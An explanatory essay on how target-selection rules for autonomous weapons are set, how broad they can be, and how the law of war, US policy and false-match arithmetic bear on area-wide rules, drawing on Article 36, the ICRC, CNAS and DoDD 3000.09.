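# Target-selection rules in autonomous weapons: how broad they can be, and who reviews them

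## What is a target-selection rule, and who sets it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. It does this by applying a target-selection rule, which consists of all the conditions under which it may attack. People set these conditions in advance, specifying what the weapon may attack, where, when, how many targets and with what certainty. Some rules are much broader than others, as two ways of attacking an air-defence radar show.

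Suppose an analyst has located an enemy radar from its emissions and satellite pictures. Officers check the finding, a commander orders a strike, and a crew fires a missile at that radar. If the missile works, it destroys an object that several people examined and judged to be a lawful target. Now suppose the same force knows only that radars of this type operate somewhere along a stretch of coast. An operator launches a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles while it searches, and sets it to attack any radar of that type inside a box on the map for the next two hours. Nobody knows at launch whether the box holds six such radars or none.

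Weapons that search for targets have existed for years. Israel's Harpy can loiter for up to two and a half hours, according to *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021). The operator of such a weapon may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet A News explained in November 2026. While the missile crew relied on a judgement about one radar, the munition's operator relied on a judgement about a description and hoped that anything matching it in the search area would be lawful to destroy.

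### Where people set the rule

Armed forces choose targets by a fixed procedure, which NATO doctrine calls the joint targeting cycle. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how staff start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it by operational, legal and other criteria until they approve some for attack. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases (goals, target identification, execution, assessment) and warns that in practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. A finer division shows more clearly where each part of a target-selection rule comes from.

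The commander's aims first determine which classes of object are worth attacking. If the aim is to open a corridor for aircraft by Thursday, for example, radars matter and fuel depots do not. Rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force, exclude other classes. Intelligence staff then find and vet candidates, and the two radar attacks differ at this step. Analysts who locate a particular radar supply a named target, which is a particular person or object that people identified before the attack. Analysts who know only the type of radar can supply only a target profile, the part of the rule that describes what counts as a target in terms a sensor can measure.

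The choice of weapon adds conditions that nobody on the commander's staff wrote. Its sensors limit the target profiles it can use, and its endurance limits how long it can search. Blanchard and Bruun point out that people may have to settle generalised target types as early as design and development, so some of the people who help set a rule may never hear of the operation in which it kills someone. A legal adviser then examines the proposed attack and may advise adding an exclusion around a hospital, shortening the time limit, or raising the certainty that the commander requires before a match counts.

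The order turns all this into an instruction. Whoever holds release authority (the rank or office with the power to order the use of a given weapon) sets the area, the hours and the number of attacks. During the strike, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with what the rule describes. This leaves little for the weapon to determine if the target is a radar at a known location, but if the rule describes a class of radars, the weapon itself selects one object from those that match. In the assessment afterwards, staff establish what the weapon hit and can tighten or withdraw the rule before the next launch.

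Sari notes that writers on the subject commonly assume that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets, and concludes that even an autonomous weapon never performs all of target selection. Its sensors and computing power fall far short of a headquarters', and Sari expects that for the foreseeable future it will take over only tasks late in the targeting cycle, such as matching an object against a profile. This seems right for present weapons, but how much of the choice people keep depends on how narrowly the operator specifies the target. An operator who names one radar leaves the weapon almost nothing to choose, while one who names a type of radar and a coastline leaves it to select which object to attack.

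### Weapon types and decision-support systems

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is essentially the one given at the start. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, provided they can select and attack targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still track an object, rank the targets chosen for it, time the shot and home in at the end on its own.

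The missile aimed at the located radar is therefore semi-autonomous. So is a loitering munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated, an example from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*. A weapon's lack of a crew, ability to circle for hours or use of artificial intelligence does not determine whether it is autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun observe that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, and a mine needs no computer.

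Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets, while people decide whether to attack. They can also filter intelligence, forecast enemy movements or recommend a course of action. Staff can use them throughout the targeting cycle, whereas an autonomous weapon acts only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun cite Israel's "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given location. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, someone must first believe the output and act on it. That is a real safeguard, but a weak one where staff trust the software more than their own judgement.

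The same weapon can fall into more than one category. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category may depend on configuration, orders and command arrangements more than on the hardware. A target-selection rule likewise applies to a particular use of a weapon, and the next user may set a broader one.

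### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners often describe a human's role in an attack by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in the use of force. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) uses definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

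DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing people as in, on or out of the loop, chiefly because a person's position depends on which task the loop covers. With adaptive cruise control, for example, a driver who steers, sets the speed and can switch the system off is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on it if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a pilot who "calls plays" for the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside crewed fighters might count as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

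*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) argues that a human is always in the loop if the loop begins at planning. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gives the example of a hypothetical missile that finds its target by computer vision where communications have failed. Nobody can recall it after launch, but a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile, as they would with today's radar-guided missiles. Horowitz adds that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person can exercise before launch, and does not require a human in the loop.

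This is a persuasive account of responsibility, since people decided to use every weapon in these examples. But it doesn't help distinguish a narrow rule from a broad one, because such a wide definition of the loop includes both an officer who fires at a located radar and one who releases a munition over a whole province. The two officers differ in how much they knew about the things their weapons would hit.

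The vagueness of "human in the loop" is also politically useful. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved that April but did not publish. The revision describes having a human in the loop to initiate actions as current practice, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present. But officials could give the same assurance after AI begins initiating actions if they counted earlier human decisions as part of the loop.

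### The law of war in brief

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, applies to attacks with any weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires a force to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct its attacks only at the former. A radar that serves only civilian air traffic is therefore not a lawful target, even if its signal closely resembles a military one. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. An attack on a military radar may therefore be unlawful beside a crowded clinic even if it would be lawful in a desert. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take practical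 steps to spare civilians, such as choosing a weapon or hour that reduces the harm, and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

### Five steps of breadth

Each of those duties is easier to meet when people know what the weapon will strike and what surrounds it. They gradually know less about both as the rule gets broader, and a five-step scale is enough to track this.

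| Step | What people settle before launch | What they leave to the weapon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object | One particular object | How to reach it | A missile fired at a located radar |
| Selected group | One particular group | Which member of the group to hit | Submunitions released over a tank formation |
| Class in a small area | A profile, within limits of place and time that let people know what else is there | Which objects match, and which of them to attack | A ship's gun set to fire at incoming missiles |
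| Class in a large area | A profile, within limits too wide for such knowledge | The same choices, in surroundings nobody has checked | Uncrewed aircraft that hunt bombers across a war zone |
| Everything in an area | A boundary, and a profile that separates very little | Almost the whole choice | A minefield that detonates under any vehicle |

Even weapons near the top of the table make some choices themselves. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes two-stage munitions in which a carrier releases guided submunitions over a group of targets, such as tanks, that operators have selected. Each submunition then picks one target within the group. The operators know which tanks are in the group, but not which one each submunition will hit. At the next step in the table, operators no longer know which targets are there.

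"Class in a small area" and every rule below it are area-wide rules, which permit attack on anything in a defined area that matches a profile, without people having identified each target. No fixed number of square kilometres divides small from large. A wide stretch of empty ocean may be more predictable than a few streets, and an area that officers surveyed at noon may have filled with people by two o'clock. The radar box in the opening example could count as small or large, depending on its size, what else emits there, and how much can change in two hours.

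The steps also do not rank weapons by danger. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, has an automatic mode for when more threats approach than a human can track, and that mode applies an area-wide rule. Horowitz reports that the US Navy has used the gun safely since 1980, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Much of that safety comes from where the gun is used, since few civilian objects fly at a warship at missile speed. A strike on a named building follows a narrower rule, but it can kill a family if the analyst had the wrong address.

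### Why the definitions remain in dispute

Governments have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but there is still no universally accepted definition, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command*. One reason is that the common definition is so broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that it includes mundane weapons that are decades old. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) list anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines among them, and complain that such a broad term confuses most discussions.

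Narrower definitions are flawed in a different way, since they can exclude weapons with broad target-selection rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence formerly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. This allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that it chose the definition for that purpose. A munition that searches an entire province for radars cannot understand intent, so the British definition would have left one of the broadest rules in use out of the debate.

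In the US directive, a "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of target does not qualify, nor does a specific type, such as one model of tank. This puts the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons between the second and third steps of the table. Gubrud (2015) objected that the original 2012 directive exempted all weapons classed as semi-autonomous from its extra certification, including those intended to kill people. The 2023 version still exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, the additional approval by top officials that US policy requires for certain autonomous weapons.

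The boundary is less firm than the wording suggests. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures maximise the chance that only the targets they selected will be in view when its seeker switches on. A missile fired at a tank formation that a scout has just reported meets that description. If the operator fires it at a valley where such tanks might turn up, however, the operator has selected a class of target. A formation reported an hour ago falls between these cases, and the directive's glossary sets no time limit on how long a group still counts as selected after it is reported. The definitions may soon change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive's procedures, according to a letter from the US senator Gallego (2026).

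## How is the rule written into a weapon?

Engineers begin writing a target-selection rule during design, and planners complete it shortly before launch. The rule covers eight things: the target profile, how certain a match must be, the area, the time window, the number of attacks, protected places and objects, the conditions for breaking off, and what the weapon does if it finds nothing or loses contact. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, calls most of these a weapon's "parameters of use". *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, proposes a checklist that would require staffs to settle several of them before every launch.

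### The fields

The idea of a target profile owes much to Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Its 2019 paper *Target Profiles* proposes using them as the basis for new legal rules. Many landmines respond to weight, some torpedoes to sound, and certain anti-tank munitions to the shape of a heat source. The sensor therefore limits which rules anyone can write into a weapon. A mine that responds to 10 kilograms cannot be set to exclude civilians, because a civilian's footstep presses on it just as a soldier's does. Most people on foot won't set off a mine that needs 150 kilograms, but a farmer's tractor will.

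Designers usually fix the range of profiles a weapon can use. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes American weapons that compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only what matches. Planners can choose from the library for a particular mission. Article 36 accepts such changes between uses, provided that someone has approved the profile for that weapon and the commander understands it. It suggests banning profiles that change while the weapon is operating, because the commander could not have judged a profile that did not exist at launch.

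Sensor readings rarely match a target profile perfectly, so somebody has to decide how close a match the weapon needs before it attacks. A strict threshold makes it pass over real targets that look slightly unusual, while a loose one makes it attack more objects that only resemble targets. Engineers establish the workable settings in testing, and a commander may choose among them if the design allows it. Deveraux argues that the certainty required should depend on the situation, with high certainty for a preplanned area where civilians may be present and less when the enemy is overrunning a position. Commanders already reason this way about artillery. But a threshold loosened in an emergency applies to every object in the area, including those unrelated to the emergency.

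For each mission, planners set the area in which the weapon may attack, within the limits of its range. This area can be much smaller than the area the weapon can fly over, because a munition can travel a long way before it starts searching. A mine is designed to stay in place, and the crew that lays it chooses where. An area limit may become a legal requirement. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), report that the draft text governments are considering in Geneva includes limiting autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter.

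Planners also choose the time window, up to the limit of the weapon's fuel or battery. The window has to cover the age of the information behind the rule as well as the length of the search, since a twenty-minute search may rely on a two-day-old survey. In a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes and Boulanin and colleagues' study builds on, the Red Cross insisted that assumptions made in planning must remain valid until the attack. Deveraux would also limit how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and suggests tying the window to events, such as the period when friendly aircraft are most exposed.

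A munition that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, but a launcher with many rounds or a salvo of single-use munitions needs a separate limit on the number of attacks. Article 36 argues that each additional attack is another opportunity for a false match, and that a weapon should not proceed from one attack to the next without a new legal decision by a person. The size of the warhead also matters, because whoever wrote the rule does not know exactly what will be beside the target.

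To protect particular places, planners can load a no-strike list of schools, hospitals or whole districts that the weapon must not attack. More ambitiously, the weapon could use its sensors to recognise protected objects, such as ambulances, and hold fire. Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible. The law also presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas this weapon would in effect require civilians to identify themselves. Commanders might also launch the weapon into places they know little about because they expect the software to identify what is there. These are good reasons not to rely on the feature, but weaker reasons to leave it out. As a sensible compromise, Article 36 suggests that operators assess the danger to civilians as if the feature did not work.

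Designers build in a way to stop an attack, which may be a command link, a self-destruct device, or software that stops the weapon if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Users adjust these before launch. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and does not allow it to widen its own mission. Deveraux explains that a weapon that cannot complete its attacks within those limits must get new instructions from an operator. If it cannot reach one, it must self-destruct or return to base.

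Losing contact mid-mission is harder to plan for than finding no target before time runs out. If the weapon is set to stop when it loses contact, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the radio link. If it is set to continue until its time runs out, it remains useful under jamming, but nobody can call it off. The commander has to choose between these settings for each mission, unless the weapon has no link, in which case its designers made the choice.

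### A measurement in place of a legal category

The law of war permits attacks on military objectives, but no sensor can directly detect whether something is one. Designers therefore pick something measurable that usually accompanies a lawful target. To identify an air-defence unit, for example, they might use the emissions of a certain type of radar. The weapon checks only the signal, so an attack depends on the assumptions that the signal comes from a radar of this type, that an enemy unit is operating it, that the unit is still fighting, and that the attack would not cause excessive harm to whatever is nearby.

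A decoy can fool a munition's seeker. A cheap transmitter that imitates a radar can draw the munition into an empty field, where it is wasted, or into a village, where it may kill people. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a constant race between armed forces that improve their seekers and adversaries that find new ways to confuse them. A profile that worked well in testing may therefore work badly a year later, even though nobody has changed it.

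Dual-use objects are hard to write rules for because soldiers and civilians own many of the same things. Article 36 describes a weapon that attacks sources of engine heat. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles could use it where only armoured vehicles drive, but on a shared road its chance of hitting one would depend on how much of the traffic was civilian. Extra conditions can reduce this problem but not remove it. Deveraux imagines munitions that monitor an enemy supply route and attack only when three or more vehicles are present, but three grain lorries travelling together would also meet that condition.

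A correctly identified target can stop being a lawful one. Boulanin and colleagues point out that legal protection can change as soon as a person's behaviour or an object's use changes, while technical characteristics may stay the same. If a radar crew surrenders but leaves the radar on, its signal still matches the weapon's targeting rule. If an earlier strike has stopped the radar from transmitting, a munition that detects emissions will not attack it, but one that recognises the vehicle's shape may hit the wreck and the medics beside it.

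This problem is more serious for some targets than for others. The philosopher Leonard Kahn, whom Deveraux cites, argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant. Deveraux replies that software could learn to recognise typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon or an enemy uniform, and that nobody has to use autonomous weapons against soldiers on foot. The second reply is stronger, because a civilian may carry a rifle and a wounded soldier still wears a uniform. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who is critical of autonomous weapons, concedes that surrender is easier to recognise in some kinds of warfare and that the question seldom arises in some roles. It does not arise, for example, when the target is an incoming missile.

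Changed surroundings can cause a problem even when the profile is accurate. If a column of refugees stops beside a radar, the radar remains a military objective, but an attack on it may now cause excessive harm. A better profile would not prevent this. People have to use the rule's other fields, by making the area smaller or the time window shorter, or else control the surroundings. For example, an international rule on certain landmines requires forces to mark, fence and monitor the minefield to keep civilians out. Article 36 notes that this can fail in practice because fences decay and the soldiers who watch them may have to flee.

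### Signatures and learned classifiers

A signature, such as a weight or a radar emission, is a criterion that engineers have written down, so someone who reads the specification can work out roughly what else would meet it. With a learned image classifier, engineers instead train the software on many labelled pictures of, say, missile launchers and other vehicles. The training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the software separates the two groups reliably, without anyone writing down what makes something a launcher.

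Mistakes are harder to foresee when a weapon relies on a trained classifier. Article 36 warns that people may be unable to identify the features that trigger recognition, and that a false match may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. A commander who knows that a munition responds to engine heat can keep it away from busy roads, but cannot tell from a classifier's high test scores whether it would mistake a crane for a launcher unless the tests included cranes. Signatures can also be tested too narrowly. If testers tried a heat profile only on armoured vehicles, they would have no basis for assuring anyone that the weapon attacks nothing else, though a careful reader of the specification could spot the gap.

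On the other hand, a picture contains far more information than a weight or heat reading, so a classifier can distinguish a tank from a bus when a crude sensor could not. CNAS expects artificial intelligence to reduce misidentification, and cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentification. People made most of those errors, which is a strong argument for helping them but does not show that a classifier working alone would have made fewer errors in the same villages. Image recognition has also improved a great deal since Article 36 and Boulanin and colleagues wrote. Even with fewer errors, a commander still needs to know where the remaining ones are likely to occur.

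Under the US directive, the relevant personnel should be able to audit and explain these systems. Deveraux doubts that explanation will always be feasible with machine learning and expects policy to shift towards audits after the event. C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published the monograph, thinks explainability is probably more important than accuracy, because commanders who understand how a system reaches its results can judge the risk and adjust its limits as conditions change. His view fits how the rule's fields work together, since commanders who cannot inspect the profile have to compensate elsewhere in the rule, with a smaller area or a place that contains few untested objects.

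### Six weapons and their rules

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, shows how the time and area fields interact. A crew fired it towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon, using a bearing and an estimated range. If the missile found no target on arrival, CNAS explains, it began a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. That area grows with the square of the flight time. At 500 knots, close to its published speed of Mach 0.75, the missile takes half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles. A 30-knot ship can move 15 nautical miles in any direction in that time, so the missile has to search about 700 square nautical miles. At twice the distance, the search area is about 2,800 square nautical miles, and merchant ships may be sailing anywhere inside it.

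At the time, the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Commanders were also reluctant to fire an expensive missile at an uncertain target. The Navy never used the missile in combat, and Scharre and Horowitz report that it was retired in the 1990s.

Sense and Destroy Armor, an American artillery round, searched a far smaller area. Each shell released two submunitions on parachutes, which scanned the ground with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors and fired downwards at any armoured vehicle they detected. Deveraux puts the scanned area at roughly 150 metres across, or less than two hectares. Deveraux classes the round as semi-autonomous because soldiers aimed it at enemy vehicles they had already located. The Army fired its limited stock during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, destroying nearly 50 vehicles.

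The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was designed to search an area about nine thousand times as large. The US military developed this small munition after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then quickly hid. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and destroy any object that matched an entry in its target library. When targets were closer, it had fuel left to search a larger area.

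It performed well in tests. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, describes a flight in which an early, unpowered version picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine later counted five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead. Yet the Pentagon never fielded it. CNAS attributes this to its leaders' fear of unintended attacks, which grew as the search area expanded or the mission lengthened. The tests could not settle that worry, because testers choose the vehicles on a range and cannot reproduce everything the weapon might find in 62 square miles of countryside. A data link would have allowed an operator to check each target, and the manufacturer flew the weapon with an operator in the loop. But a link added cost and gave the enemy something to attack.

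The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, had a broad target-selection rule but was used where that rule posed little risk. It was a torpedo in a capsule, anchored in deep water, that detected submarines by sound and ignored surface ships. Once activated, it could wait for a target and attack without further human involvement. CNAS judges that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The target profile did not need to distinguish Soviet submarines from American ones, because the Navy's navigation orders kept American submarines away. Deveraux describes the mine as a barrier against Soviet submarines in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

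Israel's Harpy, which searches a designated area for enemy radars, is the closest real counterpart to the munition in the opening example. In a 2015 survey, Scharre and Horowitz found no other operational loitering munition that selected its own targets. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a passage quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). That is more than three times as long as the original Harpy, so unless its users set a shorter window, a weapon with the same profile has that much more time to encounter something they did not anticipate.

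Aegis, the air-defence system that has been standard on US Navy warships for decades, lets the crew change the rule during the fighting. Operators set the conditions for an attack, and the system's modes give it more or less authority to fire without approval. Like the Phalanx gun, it can respond automatically to large missile raids, over an area that moves with the ship. The crew can quickly take back control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Scharre and Horowitz add that operators of such defences are beside the equipment and can shut it down even if the software fails. They may be too late to prevent the first mistaken shot but can prevent further ones.

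### An illustrative rule card

The invented card below fills in the rule for the munition that hunts radars along a coast. It describes no real weapon, place or operation, and its numbers are only examples.

| Field | Invented entry | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Emissions of one model of military air-defence radar | Engineers wrote the library entry; the planner selected it for this mission |
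| Certainty of match | The stricter of two tested settings | Engineers defined the settings; the commander chose one |
| Area | A coastal box of 12 by 8 kilometres, which a drone crew surveyed at 13:00 | The planner |
| Time window | 14:00 to 16:00 the same day | The commander |
| Number of attacks | One per munition, with two munitions launched | The design fixes one each; the commander set the total |
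| Protected places and objects | No attack within 1 kilometre of the hospital, the civil airport or the refugee camp | The legal adviser proposed the zones; the commander approved them |
| Breaking off | On the operator's command, after a navigation fault, or on leaving the box | Engineers built in the functions; the planner entered the boundary |
| If it finds nothing | At 16:00 it flies to a checked, empty point at sea and self-destructs | Engineers built in the function; the planner chose the point |
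| If it loses contact | After five minutes it stops searching and flies to the same point | The commander |

Suppose a mobile clinic parks beside a radar in the middle of the box at 15:10. The radar's emission matches, the hour is permitted, and the hospital, airport and camp are all several kilometres away, so the attack meets every condition on the card. Only an operator who learns about the clinic and reaches the munition in time can stop the attack.

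## What changes when the rule covers an area instead of a named target?

A commander who sets an area-wide rule knows only the limits within which the weapon will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (updated March 2026) concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

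The invented rule card for the coastal munition keeps that task manageable because it limits the weapon to one model of radar, 96 square kilometres, two hours and two attacks. Planners could widen each limit separately, and each change would deprive the commander of a different kind of knowledge.

### Four ways to widen the card

Suppose the planner widens the target profile to include other air-defence radars, then all military vehicles, and finally the kinds of lorry the enemy uses. Only armed forces own the radar on the original card, but civilians own lorries too, so the commander no longer knows who is operating the lorries the weapon finds. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are lawful targets only while in military use, such as a requisitioned car taking soldiers to the front. It warns that a weapon meant for soldiers'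 converted utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

A target profile can also become broader without anyone adding a class to it. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them, and about a 3 in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of matching 15 chosen beforehand. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocents. Similarly, a target profile that accepts any few of many features is broader than one that requires the same number of specific features.

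When the area is wider, the commander knows less about the surroundings. If the planner doubles both sides of the box, it covers 384 square kilometres instead of 96. The drone crew that surveyed the original box would need about four times as long for this one, and the no-strike list protects only places that somebody has recorded. The extra ground may also hold few radars, since staff probably drew the first box where they expected to find them.

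The longer the time window, the less the commander knows about whether the survey still holds. Suppose the window closes at 23:00 instead of 16:00, so that it lasts nine hours, about as long as the Harpy NG can fly. If 30 vehicles an hour enter the box, 270 will have entered by the end instead of 60, and none of them was there when the drone crew looked. The state of the war may also change in that time. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, points out that even an attack on an authorised target could be "unintended" if, for example, the two sides negotiated a ceasefire after the authorisation.

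Finally, the commander could permit twenty attacks instead of two. Each attack changes the area for the next one, because rescuers arrive and drivers flee. Later attacks may also have less military value. If destroying six radars opens the air corridor, destroying a seventh gains little, but the weapon will still attack it. Under the original card, someone has to decide to launch a third munition and can first check what the other two hit, but a single order for twenty attacks removes that pause.

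Planners can loosen one limit and tighten another to compensate. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision to compensate for unpredictability. How much the tighter limit compensates depends on what is in the area, and a short formula gives a rough estimate.

### The arithmetic of false matches

Let M be the number of lawful targets in the area and C the number of other objects that the weapon might examine. The detection rate, s, is the share of lawful targets that the weapon recognises and attacks. The false-match rate, f, is the share of the other objects that it mistakes for targets. On average the weapon attacks sM lawful targets and fC other objects, so the expected share of wrongful attacks is

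fC / (sM + fC).

The table applies the formula to several invented cases.

| Case | M | C | s | f | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet area | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Busy area | 10 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| Busy area, far better profile | 10 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Busy area, stricter match | 10 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
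| Quiet area, most targets gone | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Ten times the quiet area, same mix | 100 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 2 | 2% |

The first two rows describe the same weapon with the same test results. It correctly ignores 99% of objects that are not targets, yet more than two-thirds of its attacks in the busy area are wrongful because that area holds so many more objects it could mistake for targets. Wrongful attacks outnumber lawful ones when the area holds more than 900 non-targets. The weapon's chance of finishing its mission without a wrongful attack is about 82% in the quiet area and about two in a billion in the busy one.

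To bring the busy area back to 2%, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate to a hundredth of its current value. A stricter match setting lowers the rate, but the weapon then misses more of its targets. Late intelligence can also raise the wrongful share, even though the weapon has not malfunctioned. If nine of the ten radars have driven away, the share rises from 2% to 18%, as the row with one remaining radar shows, and if all ten have left, every attack is wrongful.

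A larger area can raise the expected number of wrongful attacks without raising the share of attacks that are wrongful. In the last row, the area, the number of radars and the number of other objects all grow tenfold, so the share stays at 2% while the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.2 to 2. In practice the share will usually rise too, because planners start with the places where they most expect targets and then extend the rule to places where they expect fewer.

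Pollanen finds the same pattern in surveillance, where searching a large enough population produces so many false alerts that a single alert is weak evidence. Police can still check a flagged person's alibi, but an autonomous weapon attacks when it finds a match.

What share would be acceptable is a separate matter. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accuses critics of holding autonomous weapons to a standard that the law's rule of distinction does not contain. The complaint is fair against anyone who demands a weapon that never errs, since people with rifles and bombs make mistakes too. But it does not justify using the weapon in the busy area, which would fail even a lenient standard. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), another working paper for Geneva, considers when operators may rely on software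 that identifies targets. Its answer depends partly on whether the rate of "false positives" is very low and whether other information supports the software's assessment. The second condition matters as much as the first, because nobody can judge whether a rate is low enough without knowing what else is in the area.

The formula counts only attacks on misidentified targets. It leaves out the harm that an attack on a genuine target does to people and objects nearby, and it counts a mistaken attack on an empty tractor the same as one on a full bus.

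### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the weapon examines each object once, makes errors independently, and has enough munitions to attack everything it matches.

A loitering munition may pass over the same lorry many times. If each pass carried an independent 1% risk of a false match, ten passes would raise the risk for that lorry to almost 10%, and the wrongful share in the quiet area would rise from 2% to about 16%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since an object that did not match on the first pass will usually look much the same on the second. But a longer time window allows more passes, in changing light and from new angles, and lets in more traffic.

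Errors are rarely independent. Suppose the 1% rate comes entirely from one model of crane lorry, which made up 1% of the vehicles in testing and falsely matches every time. The weapon would make no false matches in a farming district with no such lorries, but in a port with 200 of them it could attack every one. The average from testing is correct, but a commander can learn very little from it about either place. A post on the ICRC's blog, *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (ICRC, 2024), gives a more troubling example. If enemy fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, an AI system might begin to treat every ambulance or school bus as a legitimate target.

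Pollanen warns that shared events, such as large gatherings, can push false alerts above the number predicted by a model that treats errors as independent. This happens when the event raises the average error rate. If the average stays the same, correlation between errors doesn't change the expected number of wrongful attacks, but more missions have none and a few have many. A run of missions without wrongful attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

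Limiting the number of attacks reduces how many are wrongful, but not the proportion. If the munitions in the busy area may attack only twice and come across objects in random order, about 1.4 of those attacks will be wrongful on average, compared with 20 without a limit. The wrongful share is still 69%. The two attacks will also destroy only 0.6 radars on average, so even a force that cared nothing for civilians would have reason to want fewer other objects in the area.

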